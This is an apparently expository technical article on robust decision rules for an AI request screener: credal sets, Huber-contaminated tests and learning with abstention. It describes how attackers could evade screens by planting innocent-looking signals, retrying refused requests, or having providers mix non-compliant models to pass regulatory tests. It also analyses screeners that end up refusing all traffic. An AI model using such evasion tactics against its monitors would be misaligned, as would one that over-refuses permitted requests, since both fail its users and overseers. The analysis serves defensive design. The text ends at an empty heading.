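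The best policy the screener can choose before seeing the marker is to answer everyone. This loses 0.80 per request regardless of how the marker relates to malice, while refusing everyone loses 0.992. No policy that uses the marker has a lower worst-case loss, because the marker might be unrelated to malice, in which case answering everyone is best.

Suppose the marker is A. The posterior probability of malice is 0 if no attacker has that value and 0.8/50, or 1.6%, if all of them do. The same holds for B, so whichever value the screener sees, its probability of malice goes from exactly 0.8% to an interval from 0 to 1.6%.

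| Act | Worst expected loss before seeing the marker | Worst expected loss after seeing either value |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Refuse | 0.992 | 1.00 |
| Refuse 99% of the time at random | 0.990 | 0.990 |

After updating, the best act under Gamma-minimax is therefore to refuse, or to refuse 99% of the time if the screener may randomise. Because the interval has dilated, the best plan before updating conflicts with the best act after it, which is called time inconsistency. A screener who updates first and then applies the rule will refuse everyone and lose 0.992 per request, though it could have foreseen this before any request arrived and lost 0.80 by ignoring the marker.

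Walley gave a simpler example of dilation. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in an unknown way. Beforehand, the probability of heads on the second toss is 1/2. After the first toss, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1. In the opposite effect, constriction, the interval narrows whatever is observed. Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023) point out in *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities* that constriction cannot happen when one updates a set by Bayes' theorem.

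With a two-valued marker, the conflict arises only if the share of attackers is between about 0.5% and 0.99%. More detailed markers make it much worse. Suppose there are 20 equally common values and only 0.1% of requests are malicious. The attackers might all use the same value, and it could be any of the 20, so the posterior could be as high as 2% whichever value the screener sees. The screener would again refuse everyone and lose 0.999 per request, ten times the 0.1 it would lose by answering everyone. Real requests vary in far more than 20 ways, so a screener that assumed the worst about each wording separately would refuse almost everything.

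Ignoring an observation can be better than using it badly. *When Ignorance is Bliss* considers someone who knows the probability of a yes-or-no event and must predict it after seeing an observation whose relationship to the event is unknown. If they update on the observation, the minimax prediction is a coin toss, which is wrong half the time. Ignoring the observation does much better if the event's probability is close to 0 or 1.

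### Two games with different opponents

*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) explains the conflict by imagining an opponent who chooses a distribution from the credal set. The best response depends on when the opponent makes that choice.

In the first game, he chooses before the observation:

1. The opponent picks a distribution from the set.
2. Chance draws the observation from that distribution, and both sides see it.
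3. The decision-maker acts.
4. Chance draws the hidden state, given the observation, and the decision-maker suffers the loss.

In the second game, the opponent sees the observation first and then picks any distribution in the set that gives that observation a positive probability.

Grünwald and Halpern prove that the equilibrium strategy in the first game is the policy with the lowest worst-case loss, as calculated before the observation. In the second game, the equilibrium strategy is to update every distribution and then minimise the worst-case loss. Someone who knows which game is being played therefore has no reason to change plans after the observation.

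In the marker example, an opponent in the first game has to divide his attackers between A and B. Putting them all on A raises the posterior on A to 1.6% but lowers it to 0 on B. In the second game, he can wait for the marker and then choose the distribution that is worst for the screener at that value. The screener then faces a posterior of 1.6% on both A and B, as if there were twice as many attackers as there are.

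The same difference appears in the running example. Suppose the share of attackers who use suspicious wording could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The screener's posterior after seeing such wording is then between 0 and 4.8%, and the rule for the second game is to refuse 99% of suspicious requests. The equilibrium policy, computed in advance, is to refuse 70% of them. Its worst-case loss is 0.044, compared with 0.050 for the 99% policy.

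In the first game, ignoring the observation and updating the whole set on it can both fail to give the best plan. Grünwald and Halpern show this by adding a small penalty for switching doors to the Monty Hall puzzle. Someone who ignores the host's choice sticks with door 1 to avoid the penalty. Someone who updates the set and then applies the worst-case rule switches about half the time. The best plan is always to switch, which finds the car with probability 2/3 whatever the host's habits.

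Other decision rules reduce the conflict. Under maximality, the screener may either answer or refuse after each marker value, because the interval includes the Bayes threshold of 1/101. It can then break the tie by following its original plan, which is to answer. Walley showed that updating every distribution is always correct if one compares acts in this way.

### Rectangular sets

The two games no longer differ if the set of distributions satisfies a condition called rectangularity. One can build a new distribution by taking the probabilities of the observations from one distribution in the set and the posterior after each observation from any distribution in the set that allows it. The posteriors for different observations can come from different distributions. The set is rectangular if it already contains every distribution built this way. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider introduced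 the general form of the condition in 2003.

Grünwald and Halpern prove that if the set is rectangular, any policy that is minimax after the observation is also minimax beforehand, whatever the losses. If every distribution in the set also gives every observation a positive probability, the converse holds and time inconsistency cannot arise. Their proof covers finitely many observations, states and acts. The two kinds of policy can also agree for some sets that are not rectangular.

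The set in the marker example is not rectangular. Combining a posterior of 1.6% for A with one of 1.6% for B gives a distribution in which 1.6% of all requests are malicious, but the screener knows that the share is 0.8%. It could add this distribution and the other missing combinations to the set. Refusal would then be best both before and after the observation, but only because the screener had discarded a fact about its traffic, so consistency alone is a poor reason to enlarge a credal set.

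Sometimes the evidence itself supports a rectangular set. Suppose A and B are separate products, the share of attackers on each is between 0 and 1.6%, and the two shares have no known connection. Learning that one share is high would then tell the screener nothing about the other. The screener should update on which product a request came from and treat each product separately. It will reach the same policy before and after it learns the product.

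### A single posterior for the worst case

A system that needs one probability can also derive it from the first game. *Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015) treats the sender and reader of a message as opponents. The sender sees the truth and picks a true message by a procedure the reader doesn't know. The reader states probabilities that minimize the worst-case expected loss.

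In one of their examples, someone rolls a fair die and can report either "1 to 4" or "3 to 6". After "1 to 4", ordinary conditioning gives each of the four numbers a probability of 1/4. But a 3 or a 4 could have produced either report. If the sender tosses a coin to choose the report after a 3 or a 4, 6,000 rolls produce about 3,000 reports of "1 to 4", and about 500 of these follow a 3, so the probability of a 3 is 1/6. When the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true number, the worst-case optimal forecast is 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4, even if the reader knows nothing about the sender's procedure.

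The number 3 has the same probability after either report. Van Ommen and colleagues call this property reverse coarsening at random, which means that each possible truth has the same posterior after every message that could accompany it. In Monty Hall, door 1 keeps its probability of 1/3 whichever door the host opens. In the marker example, the same condition leaves the probability of malice at 0.8% after either A or B, so the screener answers.

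For some kinds of message, the same posterior is optimal for a wide range of losses, but those results require losses that treat the possible truths symmetrically, which refusal losses of 100 and 1 do not. A single posterior also doesn't always determine a policy, as the 70% refusal rate showed. The paper also notes that senders who try to be as uninformative as possible are rare in practice. An attacker wants an answer, and confusing the screener is useful to him only if it helps him get one.

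### Which game a prompt writer plays

A person who studies the policy and then writes a prompt is usually playing the first game, because he knows what he wants the answer for and chooses his wording before the screener sees the prompt. Knowing the policy does not change this, since a worst-case loss computed beforehand already allows for that knowledge, as long as any random draws stay secret. Grünwald and Halpern do not discuss prompts, so this application depends on how well their games describe screening.

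How the screener should plan depends most on whether the limit on attackers covers all messages together. If 0.8% of all requests are malicious, more attackers using one wording means fewer using another, so the screener can plan for all the traffic together. If there is only a separate limit for each kind of message, the screener has to plan for the worst case in each.

Timing matters when attackers can react to the observation. Suppose A and B are two versions of the screen, and a public notice shows each morning which one is running. Attackers read the notice before deciding whether to send anything. An average of 0.8% over past days does not limit how many attacks will arrive today, so the second game is the better model.

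The screener also has to commit to its policy. A model that reasons separately about each request and assumes the worst about its sender behaves as if it were in the second game, even when its users are in the first. Anthropic advises Claude to imagine 1,000 people sending the same message. This does not prevent the mistake if the model imagines an unusually hostile group every time, because the imagined attackers across all messages would then far outnumber the real ones.

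Finally, the share of malicious requests may depend on the policy. If refused attackers try again and double their requests, that share rises from 0.8% to about 1.6%, which is above the threshold of 1/101. If it stayed there, refusing everyone would be better than answering everyone in either game.

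## Statistical tests when a share of the data is hostile

A screener often has several signals about the same user, such as messages from one account, and an attacker can plant innocent-looking ones among them. A signal's likelihood ratio is its probability from a malicious user divided by its probability from a benign one. In the running example, the ratio is 40 for suspicious wording (80% divided by 2%) and about 0.2 for plain wording. If the signals are independent within each group of users, the posterior odds of malice are the prior odds multiplied by all the ratios.

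### One planted signal

Suppose three signals have likelihood ratios of 8, 8 and 1/1,000 for malice over innocence, and an attacker planted the last. The product is 0.064, so the combined evidence favours innocence by about 16 to 1. The two genuine signals alone would have favoured malice by 64 to 1.

Huber (1965) pointed out in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* that a single ratio close to zero or infinity can override all the others. He proposed clipping each ratio, which means replacing any value above an upper limit or below a lower limit with that limit. With illustrative limits of 1/10 and 10, two ratios of 8 and one below 1/10 give a product of 8 × 8 × 1/10 = 6.4. Planting a signal with a ratio of one in a million would therefore help an attacker no more than planting one with a ratio of 1/10.

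Clipping reduces the damage but does not remove it. With the running example's prior and losses of 100 and 1, the screener should refuse when the product is above about 10, so 6.4 is not enough. One more genuine signal with a ratio of 8 would justify refusal, compared with three more without clipping.

### The contamination model

The right limits depend on how much of the data an attacker might control. In Huber's contamination model, the screener starts with an assumed distribution P for one group's signals and allows the true distribution to be any P′ of the form

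P′ = (1 − ε)P + εH.

Here ε is the contamination level and H can be any distribution. When there are finitely many kinds of signal, this is the same as requiring P′(x) ≥ (1 − ε)P(x) for every signal x.

These distributions form a credal set. Mixing two of them changes only the hostile part and leaves (1 − ε)P as it was, so the result has the same form. The set is also closed, because limits of its distributions still satisfy the inequalities. The lower probability of an event A is (1 − ε)P(A), and its upper probability is (1 − ε)P(A) + ε, unless A is impossible or certain.

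With ε at 5%, the share of messages that look suspicious could range from 1.9% to 6.9% for benign users and from 76% to 81% for malicious users. These ranges define two credal sets, and the screener must decide which one a user's messages came from.

### Why the clipped test is minimax

The hardest case for the screener is the pair of distributions, one from each set, that are most alike. In the example, this happens when all the contamination in benign traffic is suspicious and all the contamination in malicious traffic is plain. The likelihood ratio is then 76/6.9, or 11.0, for suspicious wording and 24/93.1, or 0.26, for plain wording.

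With more kinds of signal, the worst contamination of malicious traffic goes to the signals with the lowest ratios and raises them all to a common floor c′. The worst contamination of benign traffic goes to the signals with the highest ratios and lowers them all to a common ceiling c″. Write P₁ for the malicious distribution, P₀ for the benign one, L for the signals with ratios below c′ and U for those with ratios above c″. The limits then solve

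c′P₀(L) − P₁(L) = ε/(1 − ε) and P₁(U)/c″ − P₀(U) = ε/(1 − ε).

The likelihood ratio between these two worst-case distributions is the original ratio clipped at c′ and c″. Statisticians call the two distributions the least favourable pair, and they play the same role in a test as a least favourable prior does in a game.

The proof that no test has a lower worst-case error has three steps:

1. Take any cut-off between the floor and the ceiling. Whatever the contamination, the probability that a benign signal's clipped ratio exceeds the cut-off is at most (1 − ε) times its uncontaminated value, plus ε. The least favourable benign distribution reaches this bound at every cut-off, because all its contamination sits at the ceiling. The mirror image holds for malicious signals.
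2. If one distribution makes high ratios more likely at every cut-off, it also makes high products of independent ratios more likely. The clipped test therefore has its highest error rates under the least favourable pair, however many signals there are.
3. Against that pair, the clipped test is the ordinary likelihood ratio test, which has the lowest possible weighted sum of the two error rates. Any other test does at least as badly against the same pair.

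Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021), in *Minimax Robust Detection*, add that the signals need not be independent, as long as each signal's distribution, given the others, stays within the set. An attacker therefore gains nothing by choosing each planted signal after seeing the earlier ones, provided he cannot exceed the share ε at any step. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests* (2024) extends Huber-robust testing to data that arrive one at a time, with tests that can stop whenever the evidence is strong enough.

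The table shows how the exact limits for the running example depend on ε. The last column assumes a prior of 0.1%.

| Contamination level | Ratio for suspicious wording | Ratio for plain wording | Posterior after one suspicious message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0.20 | 3.85% |
| 1% | 26.6 | 0.21 | 2.59% |
| 5% | 11.0 | 0.26 | 1.09% |
| 20% | 3.0 | 0.46 | 0.30% |
| About 44% | 1 | 1 | 0.10% |

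At about 44%, the two credal sets meet and the signals become worthless. At about 5.7%, one suspicious message is already not enough to justify refusal under losses of 100 and 1. A larger credal set thus makes this screener more lenient, whereas a higher upper limit on the share of attackers made it stricter.

Much of this leniency comes from assuming that benign traffic is contaminated too. Fauß and colleagues' formulas allow a different contamination level for each group. If attackers plant innocent signals in 5% of their own messages and nobody tampers with benign users' messages, the ratio for suspicious wording falls only from 40 to 38, and the floor still protects against the planted signals. A screener mainly worried about evasion should therefore not assume equal contamination in both groups.

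### Which credal sets reduce to a single pair

A least favourable pair lets the screener replace two sets with two distributions and run an ordinary test. Huber and Strassen (1973), in *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities*, found a general condition for this. Let v(A) be the upper probability of A over a set. The condition, which mathematicians call 2-alternating, is that

v(A or B) + v(A and B) ≤ v(A) + v(B) for all events A and B,

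where the set contains every distribution that never exceeds v. The contamination model satisfies it. If A and B can both happen, each side includes ε twice and the two sides are equal. If they cannot, the left side includes ε only once.

Huber and Strassen showed that the condition is also necessary "in a certain sense", and Bednarski (1982) gave a related characterisation. Some natural sets fail it. In *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing*, Gül (2026) notes that sets defined by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a common measure of how far one distribution is from another) have no such pair for finite samples. A randomised minimax test exists for one observation, but it does not extend to several. Gül proves that whenever a minimax test exists for finite samples, it matches the solution for very large samples, which is often easier to derive.

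So the shape of a credal set matters as well as its size. A screener who wants a fast test with an exact guarantee has a practical reason to prefer contamination sets, even if another shape describes the evidence slightly better.

### When epsilon is wrong

Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, study how many observations a test needs to keep the sum of its two worst-case error rates at or below 10%. They find that a tiny change in ε can change this number enormously.

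In screening terms, the main example has a rare sign of honesty, such as a phrase that appears in a small share 2s of benign messages and never in malicious ones. Two other kinds of message have probabilities of 1/2 − 10s and 1/2 + 8s among benign users, and 1/2 each among malicious users. Once attackers can plant the phrase in about a share 2s of their messages, it no longer helps tell the two groups apart, and only the slight differences in the other two kinds remain.

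If attackers plant phrases at exactly this critical level but the screener assumes a slightly lower one, the test still counts each phrase as weak evidence of innocence, and the planted phrases can outweigh the genuine evidence. The probability of clearing a malicious user then approaches 1 as messages accumulate. If the screener instead overestimates ε, planning for the critical level when the true level is slightly lower, it discards a phrase that was still informative and needs more data.

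Applying their formulas to three frequencies of the phrase gives these approximate figures:

| Share of benign messages with the phrase | Underestimate of ε that makes the test fail | Growth in data needed if the screener plans for the critical level instead of 10% less |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 24% | 1.2 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.5% | 17 times |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.8% | 170 times |

As the phrase becomes rarer, the smallest underestimate that causes failure shrinks towards zero as a proportion of ε, and the amount of extra data needed grows as a power of 1/s. But even the case in the first row requires more than 100,000 messages, so this extreme sensitivity matters much more to someone looking for faint patterns across a whole service than to someone judging an account from 20 messages.

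Vallinayagam and colleagues also find that the data requirement changes by at most a constant factor when contamination is very small compared with the difference between the two groups, or when ε changes by an amount of order ε². Deleting signals raises the requirement about as much as adding them at nearly the same level, but this comparison assumes a test designed for each kind of contamination. A screener therefore cannot rely on a test for planted signals to work against users who withhold evidence.

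They then compare an oblivious attacker with an adaptive one, who in their model sees all the data before choosing what to change. Up to constant factors, the amount of data the screener needs against an adaptive attacker at level ε lies between the amounts it needs against an oblivious one at 0.99ε and at 1.01ε. Any other small margin could replace the 1%. The two attackers can still require very different amounts of data, because a 1% change in ε can itself matter greatly. Their adaptive attacker also has a fixed budget, whereas someone probing a deployed screen may respond to a refusal by sending more messages.

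### Choosing the size of the set

Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) point out in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* that nobody can estimate ε from the data when the hostile source is unspecified. Planted signals that look exactly like genuine ones cannot be detected. They recommend the Scheffé test, which does not use ε. The test finds the set of signals that best separates the two groups, measures the share of observations that fall in it, and picks the group whose expected share is closer to the measured one.

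In the running example, this test labels an account malicious if more than 41% of its messages look suspicious. With 20 messages and 5% contamination, the guarantee of Chen and colleagues limits the sum of the two error rates to about 4%. The guarantee holds for any contamination below 39%. However, the test ignores how strong each signal is. In the example with the rare phrase, it would need roughly the larger amount of data whatever the true contamination. It also treats the two errors as equally bad, so a screener with losses of 100 and 1 would have to correct for that.

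A screener who uses ε has to base it on knowledge of the system, such as which signals users write and which come from records they cannot alter. As with the upper limit on the share of attackers, the exact value matters only if the decision changes within the plausible range. If it does, a modest overestimate is usually the safer mistake, because it requires more data or reduces accuracy, while an underestimate can remove the guarantee. A large overestimate is not safer, because the sets grow with ε and eventually meet.

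Even with the right ε, a test built for the least favourable pair can be slow to detect an attacker who is easy to spot. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs*, offer an adaptive test that needs no model of attackers. The screener specifies a benign distribution and a total variation distance, which is the most that any event's probability may differ from its benign value. The test checks for evidence that a user's distribution is farther than this from the benign one.

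The evidence starts at 1. Before each new message, the test estimates the user's habits from the earlier ones. When the message arrives, the test multiplies the evidence by the ratio of the message's probability under that estimate to its benign probability, clipped at limits that depend on the estimate. The screener acts if the evidence reaches 1/α. For any user within the range, the probability that this ever happens is at most α, even if the screener checks after every message.

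Suppose benign users' messages look suspicious 2% of the time, the permitted difference is one percentage point and α is one in 1,000. A user whose rate is 80% would trigger the test after roughly 3 messages, and a user whose rate is 10% after roughly 130, plus some extra messages in each case while the test estimates the user's rate. These figures come from a formula that becomes exact only as α approaches zero.

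The test has two drawbacks for a screener. An attacker can stay within the range by using suspicious wording in fewer than 3% of his messages, and a user outside the range may be unusual rather than hostile. A security researcher, for example, could send suspicious messages every day, and each would count as further evidence of hostility. Any test that multiplies ratios has the same problem, because the 2% is an average over benign users, who do not all write alike.

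### Rules for companies that respond to the test

Test-takers can also change their whole behaviour or decline the test. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies this for a regulator and the companies that provide AI models. The regulator cannot see inside a model and judges it only by evidence Z, such as its errors on test cases. Each provider knows the distribution P of the evidence its model will produce, and the regulator's rule classifies each distribution as compliant or non-compliant.

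A provider who enters the market pays a fee C and chooses a licence π from a menu before the evidence arrives. The licence then lets it earn π(Z), which is between zero and a fixed cap. The regulator wants a menu with two properties:

- if P is non-compliant, E_P[π(Z)] ≤ C for every licence, so the provider has no reason to enter;
- if P is compliant, E_P[π(Z)] > C for at least one licence, so the provider enters.

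Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu exists if and only if the non-compliant distributions form a credal set, meaning a closed and convex one. The set must be convex because expected earnings are averages. If every licence yields two non-compliant models at most C in expectation, it also yields any random mixture of them at most C, so no menu can admit the mixture while excluding both models. The set must be closed because expected earnings change continuously with P. Conversely, if the set is closed and convex, a geometric argument shows that for each compliant distribution, some function of the evidence separates it from the set, and the regulator can rescale that function into a licence.

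A rule for screens might require that harmful requests the screen answers make up less than 5% of test cases, and that harmless requests it refuses also make up less than 5%. A lenient screen with rates of 8% and 0% fails, and so does a strict one with 0% and 8%. But a provider who tosses a coin between them for each request has rates of 4% and 4%, which pass. No menu can enforce this rule perfectly, although each requirement would be enforceable alone. Singh and colleagues note that checklists generally have this problem, as do rules about a model's accuracy on its worst-served group.

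The regulator can instead prohibit every mixture of non-compliant distributions. Here that means requiring the two rates to add up to less than 5%, which would exclude an honest provider with rates of 3% and 3%. The regulator can also regulate a single weighted average of the errors, which is always enforceable.

In one experiment, the regulator prohibited three distributions over three outcomes, each giving probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30% in a different order. A provider mixed them equally. It obtained a profitable licence when the regulator tested against each of the three distributions separately, but not when the regulator tested against all their mixtures. In another experiment, models had to classify birds in photographs without relying on the background. The fee was 15, and earnings were capped at 250. A provider whose model was trained to do well on its worst group earned the full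 250, while one whose model was trained in the ordinary way failed to recover the fee.

A licence is in effect a statistical test whose null hypothesis is that the provider is non-compliant. The highest permitted rate of false approvals is the fee divided by the cap, which is 6% in the bird experiment. Huber and Strassen's tests can therefore serve as licences, but only for credal sets that meet their stricter condition.

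The theorem supports credal sets for a different reason than the arguments about belief do. The set describes what the regulator prohibits, so it must be convex even if the regulator has a single, exact prior. The result assumes that providers maximise expected profit, know how their own models will perform, and cannot behave differently during the test.

Whether mixing counts as cheating depends on what the evidence measures. The coin-tossing provider has error rates of 4% and 4% when each request arrives once. But if attackers can repeat a refused request and the provider tosses the coin again, five attempts raise the first rate to 7.75%, almost that of the lenient screen. A regulator concerned about such attackers would have to include repeated attempts in the evidence.

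## Learning guarantees when the system may abstain

Huber's tests need a limit on the hostile share of the data. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) introduced a learning-theory model without this limit, in which an attacker may send any number of requests.

An adversary first picks a distribution for clean requests and a rule that correctly labels every possible request as harmful or harmless. The rule belongs to a class that the learner knows. In each of T rounds:

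1. The adversary decides whether to inject a request of his own. If he doesn't, the next request is a random draw from the clean distribution.
2. The learner labels the request or abstains.
3. The learner sees the correct label, but never finds out whether the request was clean.

The learner's error is the number of wrong labels on all requests plus the number of abstentions on clean ones (false abstentions). Abstaining on an injected request does not count as an error. A learner used as a screen answers requests it labels "harmless" and refuses those it labels "harmful" or abstains on. A wrong label therefore means either answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one, and both count equally.

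### Why a screen that must always choose can fail

Suppose the screener scores each request from 0 to 1, and every request that scores above some unknown cut-off is harmful. Two standard measures of complexity give very different values for threshold rules like this.

A class of rules shatters a set of requests if, for every way of labelling them, some rule in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Threshold rules have a VC dimension of 1. They shatter a single score but no pair, because no cut-off makes the lower score harmful and the higher one harmless. When all requests are random draws from one distribution, a finite VC dimension is enough for learning.

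The Littlestone dimension of a class of rules determines how many mistakes an adversary who picks the requests can force on a learner that must label everything. It is defined using trees in which each node is a request, with one branch for each label leading to the next request. The class shatters a tree if, for every path from top to bottom, some rule in the class agrees with all the labels on that path. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree that the class shatters.

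With threshold rules, an adversary can force the learner to make unlimited mistakes. The adversary starts with a score of 0.5, then moves to 0.25 if that score is harmful, since the cut-off must be lower, or to 0.75 if it is harmless, and keeps halving the range this way. Whichever label the learner picks, the other is still possible, so the learner can be wrong every time. This requires scores of unlimited precision. If scores are rounded to a million levels, the halving ends after about 20 steps.

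Abstention removes the problem because the learner can abstain on any score between the highest already shown to be harmless and the lowest already shown to be harmful, so it never mislabels a request. After n clean requests, the newest can have fallen in this gap only if its score is the closest to the cut-off, on either side, of all the clean scores. At most two requests fit that description, and the clean requests could equally well have arrived in any order, so the chance that the newest is one of them is at most 2/n. Over a million clean requests, the expected number of false abstentions is therefore at most about 28. Injected requests can only narrow the gap, so they can't raise this bound.

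Labelling only when certain is too strict for most classes. If the harmful scores could form a short interval anywhere in the range, an undiscovered interval might lie between any two harmless scores, and the learner would have to abstain on almost everything. Goel and colleagues suggest that the learner should instead give a score the label of its two neighbours when they share one. Each mistake then reveals an interval or a gap the learner did not know about, so the number of intervals limits the number of mistakes.

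### From batches to streams

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, had already proved a guarantee for requests that arrive in batches. Their learner trains a rule h on n correctly labelled clean requests. An adversary who knows h, the data and the algorithm then replaces as many of n new requests as he likes. The learner sees the whole altered batch, without labels, before deciding which requests to reject. It needs to see the batch because an adversary who finds one request that h gets wrong can fill the batch with copies of it.

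The algorithm, called Rejectron, searches the class for a second rule that agrees with h on every training request but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the batch. It rejects the requests on which the two rules disagree, and repeats until it finds no such rule. The correct rule agrees with h on the training data, so when the search ends, h can mislabel at most a share ε of the batch. The algorithm never rejects a training request, so it rarely rejects unaltered new ones, which come from the same distribution. With a VC dimension of 10 and a million requests, wrong labels and false rejections are each very likely to stay below about 2%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some classes, no method can get a combined rate below the order of √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension.

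A screen cannot wait for a full batch before answering, although it could run this check on the previous day's log. For streams, Goel and colleagues give a learner that knows the clean distribution and, over T rounds, makes at most d² ln T mistakes and 6d false abstentions on average. With d = 10 and a million rounds, these bounds are about 1,400 mistakes and 60 false abstentions. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrects some inaccuracies in the proofs. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reduces the figures to about 480 mistakes and two false abstentions.

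### The weighted shattering potential

Their method measures how much the learner still has to find out about clean traffic. Let V be the set of rules it has not yet excluded, and ρₖ(V) the probability that V shatters k random clean requests. The weighted shattering potential is

Θ(V) = 1 + βρ₁(V) + β²ρ₂(V) + … + βᵈρ_d(V),

where the screener chooses β. When a request arrives, the learner computes what the potential would be if the request were harmless, and what it would be if the request were harmful. If both values exceed three quarters of the current potential, it abstains. Otherwise it picks the label with the larger value. After a mistake, it discards every rule that gives the wrong label.

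A mistake means that the correct label was the one with the smaller value, so each mistake cuts the potential by at least a quarter. The potential starts no higher than (1 + β)ᵈ and cannot fall below 1, because V always contains the correct rule. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

d × ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3).

When the learner abstains, the two values add up to more than 3Θ/2, where Θ is the current potential. Their sum can exceed Θ only because of sets that V still shatters after the new request is added to them. The potential gives a set of k + 1 requests β times as much weight as a set of k, so the excess for a random clean request is at most Θ/β on average. Abstaining requires an excess of more than Θ/2, so the learner abstains on such a request with probability at most 2/β.

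With d = 10 and a million rounds, setting β to a million gives the 480 mistakes and two false abstentions. The limit on mistakes holds in every run, including against adaptive attackers, however many requests they inject.

For threshold rules, the potential is 1 plus β times the share of clean traffic in the gap. With β at a million, the learner abstains only once less than a millionth of clean traffic falls in the gap. Until then it guesses, and the bound allows up to 48 mistakes. The rule that gives a label only when the label is certain makes no mistakes and about 28 false abstentions, so it suits a screener for whom a harmful answer is 100 times as bad as a false refusal.

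That screener should also choose a smaller β for richer classes. With d = 10 and β = 1,000, the limits are about 240 mistakes and 2,000 false abstentions. Even if every mistake incurred a loss of 100, the total loss would be at most 0.026 per request, compared with 0.044 at the equilibrium of the running example. But the learner has advantages that the screener in the example lacks, including knowledge of the clean distribution.

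### When clean traffic is unknown

This knowledge has to be extremely precise. When β is a million and d is 10, the last term of the potential has a weight of 10⁶⁰, so the decision can be affected by probabilities as small as 10⁻⁶⁰, which are too small to estimate from any log of past requests.

Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, prove that an adversary can force a learner that doesn't know the clean distribution to make on the order of √T errors over T requests, even when the VC dimension is 1. In outline, a million requests arrive in 1,000 blocks of 1,000. Each block draws on about 1,000 new kinds of request, one of them harmful. One block, picked at random, is clean traffic, and the adversary injects the other 999. The learner can't tell from the stream which block is clean. When a new kind appears, the label "harmless" is wrong about once in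 1,000 times. Abstaining is an error only if the block is the clean one, which has the same probability. Either way, the learner makes on the order of 1,000 errors. A learner that knew the clean distribution could recognise the clean block and abstain in all the others without error.

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee for every class with a finite VC dimension when the clean distribution is unknown and the attacker is oblivious. Their errors grow as T to the power 3/4, apart from logarithmic factors. Blanchard and colleagues closed the gap. For any α from 0 up to but not including 1, their learner makes

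- mistakes of order Tᵅ, and
- false abstentions of order d × T¹⁻ᵅ.

For some classes, no learner can do better by more than a constant factor. The product of the two errors is about dT, so reducing one raises the other in proportion. With d = 10 and a million rounds, and leaving out the constants, the options include:

| Mistakes | False abstentions |
|---|---|
| 32 | 316,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 |
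| 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 32,000 | 320 |

The learner cannot estimate shattering probabilities from past requests, because an attacker can distort the frequencies by repeating requests. It instead counts the sets of past requests whose labels would become uncertain if it discarded them. Blanchard and colleagues show that only about 2d/β past requests would have caused an abstention if they had arrived last. Since clean requests are equally likely to arrive in any order, the chance of abstaining on the i-th clean request is at most about 2d/(βi).

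The constants are large enough to matter. When the two errors are roughly balanced, the proof for a slightly simpler version of the learner guarantees at most about 11,000 mistakes and 39,000 false abstentions. In the running example, only 1,000 of every million requests are malicious, so a screen could answer every malicious request and stay within the guarantee.

Adaptive attackers are even harder to handle, because their later requests may depend on earlier clean ones, so reordering the clean requests could change the attack. The known guarantees cover only classes with extra structure, such as linear rules, which label a request by whether a weighted sum of its features exceeds a limit. For linear rules with 10 features, the bound contains a term of order 10⁵ × (ln T)⁵. At a million rounds that term is about 50 billion, far more than the number of rounds, so the guarantee is empty. Nobody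 yet knows whether a learner can cope with adaptive attackers for every class of finite VC dimension. A real attacker rarely sees other people's requests, but he does see how the screen treats his own, so he isn't oblivious either.

### How well the model fits refusals

The assumption that abstaining on an attack carries no penalty suits a system that screens requests, since refusing a malicious request prevents harm and has no downside. Yu and Blanchard mention content moderation, where abstaining could trigger a cautious default. The other assumptions fit screening less well.

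The learner must find out when it was wrong. Blanchard and colleagues motivate their model with a processor that guesses which way a program will branch and soon learns whether it was right. They also treat a version that hides the label after every abstention, much as a refusal hides what answering would have led to, and obtain essentially the same trade-off against oblivious attackers. But this version still reveals every mistake, whereas a screener who answers a harmful request may never learn that it was harmful. If the screener discovered one mistake in ten at random, an attacker could repeat each successful request about ten times on average before the screener reacted, raising the limit of 480 mistakes to an average of about 4,800.

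The model also assumes that some rule in the class is always right, which is plausible if harm depends only on the content of a request. But in the running example, malicious and benign users send the same wording, so no rule based on wording can always be right. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule in the class errs at a rate η, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of √η. In the example, labelling every request harmless is wrong only 0.1% of the time, but the square root of that rate is about 3.2%. Heinzler gives the first analysis for streams with noisy labels, but it covers only threshold rules.

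A low VC dimension, d, is another strong requirement. With β at a million, the known-distribution bound allows 48 mistakes for each unit of d. A linear rule with 1,000 features has a VC dimension of 1,001, so the bound rises to about 48,000 mistakes in a million requests. Adding features may make it more likely that some rule is always right, but it weakens the guarantee.

Finally, clean traffic must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. News events and product launches break this assumption by bringing new kinds of honest request all at once, and so do honest users who rephrase a request after a refusal. The learner may then abstain on many clean requests, and the bound on false abstentions no longer applies.

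### What a fast filter cannot do

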